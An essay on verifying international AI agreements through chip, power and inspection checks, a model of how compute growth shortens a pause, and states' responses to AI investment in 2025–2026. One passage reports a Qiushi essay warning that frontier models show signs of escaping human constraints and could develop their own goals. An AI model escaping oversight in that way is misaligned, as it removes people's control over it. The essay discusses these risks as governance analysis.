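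A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), combines these methods. Governments would start with the sales records of chip makers, on the reasoning that even secret state projects probably bought their chips through traceable channels. They would look for heat and power lines from the air, compare electricity records, and send people to check suspicious sites. Electricity records are less sensitive than most intelligence, so states can share them more easily.

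Large data centres are therefore more like battleships than aircraft factories. They take time to build and are hard to hide, so states could limit the number or size of new ones without exposing much that rivals cannot already see. Such a limit would affect chips already installed less, and would not restrict how their owners use them.

### What only an inspector could learn

Nobody can tell from outside whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions, or whether a model has passed the safety tests that a treaty requires. An inspector who could read a developer's code could find out both, but might also learn how to build the same model. With AI, this is probably a greater security risk than revealing targets, because a rival already knows where the largest sites are but not the methods that put a developer ahead. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, inspections would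 mainly improve the rival's prospects in an arms race.

Several proposals try to answer the inspector's question without showing the code. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check compliance:

- security features built into AI chips, which record what the chips do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
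- sensors that measure physical signals such as power use
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

The sensors would let the other state check what a developer declares it has run, without seeing the model, the data or the code. A small computer cluster that both sides trust repeats parts of the declared work to check that the results match. Power meters show roughly how much computing the site did in total. If the declared work does not add up to that total, the developer has left something out.

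*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests an even narrower check. When many chips train a model together, they repeat the same cycle of work, and their power use rises and falls with it. A meter outside the chips can detect this pattern even when the operator claims to be serving customers, and many attempts to disguise it fail. The method covers training in which the chips work in step. Like the sensor in the 1987 missile treaty, it checks for one thing and reveals little else.

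These tools are not ready for a treaty between rivals. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the checks on and around chips until researchers have made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that picks loyal staff. A state that lets a rival attach equipment to its chips also has to be sure the equipment cannot copy a model or shut the site down, so both sides would have to examine it thoroughly. A state that fears the mutual sabotage Barnett and Scher describe has a further reason to distrust anything that makes its projects easier to see.

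Limits on research would be harder to check than limits on compute, because researchers don't need a conspicuous building. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods and ranks them informally by weighing their effectiveness against drawbacks such as lost privacy. New technology does not always ease the trade-off between transparency and security. In a seminar announced in the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, Vaynman examined where monitoring with AI or very small satellites would make a state easier to check but also less secure.

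The trade-off also depends on where the sites are and who owns them. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be milder when civilian firms own the sites and a free press already reports on the country. By that reasoning, the United States would expose fewer military secrets than China by admitting inspectors, but it would also gain less from being inspected, because outsiders can already learn more about it. Its firms would still risk valuable trade secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests building AI data centres away from military sites, so that inspectors who visit the data centres do not learn about the military sites. This would not help if the armed forces ran their own systems on the same chips.

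### How compute growth erodes an agreement

Even good monitoring may not be enough for long. In Gan's example of a joint pause, the follower is six months behind the leader. At first, 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader and the rest from its own research. If the follower cheats while the leader stands still, it has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. But compute doubles every six months during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster.

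Each state values the pause at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and an undetected breakout at 3.2. If getting caught cheating leads to the race, a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter a state from cheating. As catch-up becomes faster, inspectors have less time to find the cheating, so each state has to spend more on monitoring to keep the chance at 32 per cent. Neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from pausing rather than racing.

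| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Monitoring cost for each state | Gain left after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

This is why the pause can hold for only about 19 months, although the visible gap between the two states does not change. If the leader needs two months to restart its own programme after a finding, the pause lasts only 11 months. It lasts about 25 months if the follower also commits to as much safety research as the leader, because a safer pause is worth more to both. Closely matched rivals have the most trouble agreeing to pause. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, so the two could not begin a pause unless monitoring were much cheaper.

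Gan counts only the resources that states spend on monitoring and leaves out the loss of security from exposed secrets, which Coe and Vaynman study. If that loss raised the burden of each unit of monitoring by a quarter for both states, the pause would last about 12 months instead of 19. Methods that reveal less could therefore lengthen an agreement even if they were no better at detection.

The date also depends on what the follower would gain from a successful breakout. Gan assumes that the leader loses its position once the follower overtakes it during the pause. In the same example, however, a leader that waited the full 36 months and then restarted would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists. If only that final result mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating, and the shrinking catch-up time would matter much less. The assumption makes more sense if a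 temporary lead has military uses.

Hidden sites also become more useful over time. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, chip performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 per year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site could hold ten times as much computing power after five years, and better training methods would get more out of it. Even if an agreement's monitoring is adequate at first, states therefore need to improve the monitoring, lower the agreement's limits or set an earlier end date. Limiting the production of new chips would address the cause more directly, but states would have to give up some of the civilian benefits of growth.

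### When monitoring should calm and when it should provoke

Monitoring should calm a rivalry when the watching state would otherwise act on suspicion and the rival is mostly doing what it says. The chance of detection has to be high enough to deter cheating, because a smaller improvement in monitoring may lead the rival to invest more often. The watching state must also learn of cheating early enough to respond, and inspectors should learn little that would help in a fight or a race. For AI, limits on large data centres and new chips come closest to meeting these conditions. Limits on how developers train their models do not meet them yet, though simple devices such as power meters could make some of those limits feasible to monitor.

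Monitoring should provoke a state that has held back because it doubts its rival's programme matters, if it then learns that the programme is close to giving the rival a decisive advantage. The danger is greatest if the watching state could stop the programme without suffering unbearable harm and has no hope of catching up. Between the United States and China, the risk of nuclear war makes an open attack unlikely, so sabotage, tighter chip controls or faster AI development are more likely responses. A deal reduces the danger because the watching state would lose concessions and promises of restraint if it acted. Spying without a deal can reveal the same lead but doesn't give the state this reason to hold back.

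## How states have responded to visible AI investment since 2025

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones on sale. The next day, American companies announced a $500 billion data-centre project. Governments have since had almost two years to match their rivals' AI investment, obstruct it, attack it, bargain over it or accept it.

### What each response would look like

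A state matches a rival when it spends more than it had planned to. It obstructs when it withholds chips, closes off rented computing power or sabotages equipment. An attack on a data centre counts as preventive only if it is meant to limit the owner's future strength. A state bargains when it offers something in return for restraint. It acquiesces when it keeps to its existing plans or joins its rival's project as a customer or partner.

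It is hard to establish that a government has raised AI spending to match a rival's. Suppose a government was going to raise spending from 100 to 140 anyway, and after a rival's announcement it spends 150. Only 10 of that is a response, though ministers may present all 150 as one. The land, power and chips for large data centres take a long time to arrange, so a project unveiled within weeks of a rival's move was probably already under way. Better evidence of matching is an official who names the rival project, a sum that exceeds earlier plans, or spending that makes no commercial sense.

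The public record also overrepresents investment, because governments publicise it but hide sabotage and have no reason to announce that they are doing nothing.

### DeepSeek, Stargate and the following weeks

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download it. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. On 21 January, the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle joined President Trump at the White House to announce Stargate. They intended to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately.

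Construction at Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, had begun in 2024, so the project was not a response to R1. Trump offered help with obtaining power, but the money was to come from the companies, their lenders and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, rather than from the government. Elon Musk immediately said that the partners did not have the money. In September 2025 the partners named five more sites and said that Stargate's planned investment now exceeded $400 billion over three years.

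Several other projects from that month came too early to be responses. Microsoft said on 3 January that it would spend $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year. Britain's government promised on 13 January to multiply its public AI computing power twentyfold by 2030. China set up a 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) AI investment fund on 17 January.

Washington then mostly urged American companies on. An executive order of 23 January 2025 made it American policy to sustain "global AI dominance". On 27 January, investors cut Nvidia's market value by nearly $600 billion because they thought firms would need fewer chips if they could train good models cheaply. Trump called DeepSeek's R1 model a "wake-up call" for American industry, though he also welcomed cheaper AI. Australia and Taiwan soon banned DeepSeek from government devices, which restricted its use but did not slow its development.

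The Chinese government embraced DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day R1 was released and one with Xi Jinping four weeks later. Within days of the Stargate announcement, the state-owned Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan ($137 billion) in finance for the AI industry over five years. The timing suggests a response to Stargate, but the sum is mostly credit, and the bank may have prepared the programme earlier. On 24 February, Alibaba said it would invest at least 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) in cloud computing and AI over three years, more than it had invested in the previous ten.

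These weeks also show that rivals respond to more than investment. R1 alarmed Americans because of what it could do for its apparent cost, which they could not have predicted by counting Chinese data centres.

### Europe names Stargate, and the Gulf joins it

President Macron gave the clearest official statement of matching. On 9 February 2025 he announced €109 billion of AI investment in France and described it as the French equivalent of Stargate. Two days later European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the AI race was "far from over" and set a target of €200 billion for the European Union, of which companies had already pledged €150 billion. By June the Commission had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in building very large AI sites.

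The bargaining models describe France's response poorly, because France does not expect to fight the United States. European leaders wanted to avoid depending on foreign suppliers for an important technology, and to keep jobs and companies at home. Much of the money promised for investment in France was also foreign, including between €30 billion and €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

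The Gulf states paid to take part in the American build-up. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and its partners said they would build a 1-gigawatt "Stargate UAE" there. Saudi Arabia launched a state AI company, Humain, the same month. These plans depended on American chips and export licences. In November 2025 the United States allowed one company in each country to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s.

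Most governments have had less choice. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen 2026) describes governments of the Global South as watching from the sidelines. They do so because a few rich countries have 87 per cent of large AI models and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital, according to World Bank figures quoted in the Chinese journal *Qiushi*. These governments have acquiesced, but they could not match or obstruct the leaders if they wanted to. China has offered itself to them as an alternative partner, and Asia Times counts 28 countries that formed AI partnerships with it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

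### China's two trillion yuan

On 9 June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that Chinese agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the sites and connect them into one network by 2028. Sovereign debt and state funds would provide most of the money. Bloomberg's sources said the discussions were at an early stage and details could change.

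The plan resembles Stargate, but its headline figure dates from January 2025, the month Stargate was announced. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials projected investment of about 2 trillion yuan over five years when three agencies published guidelines for national data infrastructure that month. The figure therefore can't be a considered response to the American spending that followed. The two figures may not describe quite the same thing, however. In 2025 officials were estimating how much investment the programme would prompt, whereas the plan that Bloomberg describes relies mainly on public borrowing. The state may have since decided to fund more of the investment itself, and that decision could be a response to American spending even if the total is not.

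The sum is also small by American standards, at about $59 billion per year, or 8 per cent of the $725 billion that Bloomberg says leading American companies were setting aside for AI in 2026. That comparison understates China's effort, because building costs less there and the plan leaves out private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent. If China adds the power grid to the plan, as Bloomberg's sources said it might, the five-year total rises to at least 5 trillion yuan, roughly what the American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

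The plan would require at least 80 per cent of the technology, including AI chips, to come from Chinese suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* warns that limited Chinese chip production could delay the 2028 target. The government seems willing to accept slower or more expensive computing so that the United States can't cut it off. If so, this part of the plan responds more to American obstruction than to American data centres. The requirement would also protect domestic industry, which is a common aim in its own right.

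| Announcement | Sum | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate, 21 January 2025 | $500 billion over four years | Companies, lenders and an Abu Dhabi investor |
| France, 9 February 2025 | €109 billion | Mostly private and foreign investors |
| European Union, 11 February 2025 | €200 billion | Companies for three quarters, public funds for the rest |
| Alibaba, 24 February 2025 | 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) over three years | Alibaba |
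| China's national network, reported 9 June 2026 | 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years | Mainly the state |

These totals do not measure money spent. They cover different periods, mix equity with loans, and sometimes overlap. For example, the French figure includes money from the UAE, and the Stargate figure includes money from Abu Dhabi. Installed chips are a better measure of what states and companies have done, and the United States remains far ahead of China on that measure.

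### Slowing down, and who would benefit

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that Trump responded the next day by saying the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins". He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces".

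Chinese commentators replied on 14 September. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University as saying that American officials feared any slowdown would let China catch up faster. Xin added that AI rules should not lock in one country's advantage. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, said the United States could not constrain China's progress.

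Amodei had proposed that democracies slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead over China. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded by complaining about fear-mongering and "vicious competition". The proposal understandably did not appeal to Beijing, since it asked China to stay behind and offered nothing in return. In Stafford and Trager's pact, the laggard at least receives the leader's older discoveries. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) took Anthropic's warning seriously but did not accept it as cover for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with China.

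On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. If Chinese developers are nine months behind, six weeks is about a sixth of the gap, and the delay does not bind any other American company. It therefore gives foreign governments little reason to change their plans. The September exchange is better evidence of how Beijing would receive a longer American pause meant to preserve a lead.

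### Talking and obstructing in the same week

After their leaders met in May 2026, the United States and China planned their first official dialogue on AI since Trump's return to office, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out their official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI in general, not a system far beyond human ability. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that neither side had made clear which incidents would count or what it would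 have to disclose.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the United States and China would exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human decision. President Biden and Xi had reached a similar agreement in 2024 about the use of nuclear weapons.

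These agreements concern accidents and the use of AI in war. They don't limit how much either state builds, and neither state is paying the other to hold back. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that the military agreement had nothing to do with the competition and that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

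The United States kept restricting China's access to advanced chips during the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten the limits, including those on chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The United States was still willing to license Nvidia's H200, but Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from China. If Chinese leaders believed that the next year or two of computing power would settle the balance of power, they would probably buy every chip they could get. Their restraint suggests that they either don't believe this or value independence more than speed.

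*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* on the same day as the new restrictions. The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could produce AI with goals of its own and even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website published a shorter version of the warning on 27 November. In models of a shared catastrophe, a government that believes this has a reason to accept limits. But the essay recommends starting cooperation with subjects of "low sensitivity", such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It blames repeated rounds of export controls for a loss of trust that has held up cooperation on military AI and on joint assessment of risks.

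Each side has explained the talks as a sign of the other's weakness. Bessent attributes them to the American lead, while Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times say Washington asked for them because it feared it was losing that lead. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* says China's motive is to buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls. If so, China hopes to gain relief from obstruction, which the United States could in principle trade for restraint. The November restrictions suggest that Washington was not ready to make that trade.

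### Drones over Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a drone that came down nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes knocked out two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's UAE region. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of Amazon's size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that banks, payment systems and delivery services lost access to their computers.

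Iran appears to have been retaliating rather than acting preventively. The United States and Israel had begun bombing Iran the day before and had killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* describes the strikes as part of a barrage of drones and missiles that Iran fired at several Gulf states in response. Iranian state media said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon supported the American military, according to torre.news' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026). That reason concerns how the computers were being used in the current war. An attacker trying to hold back American AI would have targeted the sites that train new models, few of which are in the Gulf, or the factories that supply the chips.

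The target did have some connection with AI. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the American military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud. The military has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations. Iran also threatened other data centres in the region. These threats appear to have had the same purpose as the strikes, which was to make supporting the United States in the war more damaging.

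The case still bears on the theory because it suggests that a state that would never start a war over a rival's compute might destroy that compute once a war was under way. Iran was already at war, so hitting a data centre added little to the losses it faced. Most attacks on nuclear facilities since 1941 also took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. The strikes also showed that a much weaker state can reach American computing power when companies build it abroad, which makes the Gulf campuses easier targets than Abilene.

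### How the predictions fare

No government has publicly threatened to bomb a rival's AI programme unless it stops, and the United States and China have both kept building. The models suggest that profitable investment would have continued even under such a threat, but events since 2025 haven't tested this.

The contest model fits China somewhat better than the United States. It predicts that a state with much less effective spending will not try to equal its rival, and China has not, but a chip shortage would produce the same result whatever Chinese leaders wanted. The model also predicts that a large lead reduces spending on both sides, but American companies have kept expanding even though most of the world's compute is already in the United States. They are probably racing each other at least as much as they are racing China, since OpenAI would lose customers to Anthropic or Google long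 before it lost them to DeepSeek.

In the bargaining models, a shift in power leads to new concessions, but few of the concessions between the United States and China since 2025 have an obvious connection to AI. At the September summit, China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal over two years, and both sides promised lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) lists these among the deals from a summit "short on breakthroughs". American compute may already have changed what the United States could expect to win by fighting, but the agreements between the two countries do not yet visibly reflect such a change.

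Buy-off deals have not appeared either, which is consistent with the argument that profits make restraint too expensive to buy. The subjects on which the two states cooperate also fit Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security, because an incident channel or an exchange of testing methods reveals little about a state's best models. But diplomats often start with easy subjects even when they have no secrets to protect, so this pattern of cooperation only weakly supports the trade-off.

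Most of the nuclear models leave out obstruction, which has been the most persistent American response to China. The United States began restricting chip exports in 2022, so neither R1 nor China's data-centre plan caused the policy. Fear of losing the lead may, however, explain why officials kept extending it.

### Why nobody has attacked

Commercial motives explain much of the spending. Companies provided most of the money in the American and European announcements and expected to earn it back from customers. These motives do not explain the export controls, which stop American firms from making profitable sales, or China's insistence on using its own chips. In both cases, governments have given up commercial gains for security or independence.

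Leaders may also doubt that AI will shift power much, or soon. China has been in no hurry to buy American chips, so its government does not seem to expect to be dominated within a few years. Spending is better evidence of what governments expect than speeches are. Trump talks as if everything depended on the race, House speaker Mike Johnson has called losing it a national security threat, and the *Qiushi* essay opens with the claim that AI is reshaping the international balance of power, but these speakers had other reasons for what they said. Trump, for example, was arguing against new rules at a time when data centres had become unpopular with voters in both parties.

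The danger of attacking a nuclear power would deter leaders whatever they believed about AI, so we can't infer from the absence of an attack whether they think AI is unimportant or think a war would be worse. The absence is also weak evidence about the probability of an attack. If the chance had been 5 per cent per year, there would have been a 91 per cent chance of no attack between January 2025 and early December 2026. Even at 20 per cent per year, the chance of no attack would have been about two thirds.

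Evidence that a government had planned an attack and then rejected it would distinguish between the two explanations, because a state that thought AI unimportant would not have bothered to plan. Such evidence usually comes out late. In the early 1960s, Kennedy's government studied ways to destroy China's nuclear programme, but historians waited decades for many of the records. If officials in Beijing or Washington have considered similar attacks on data centres since 2025, the public would probably not know.
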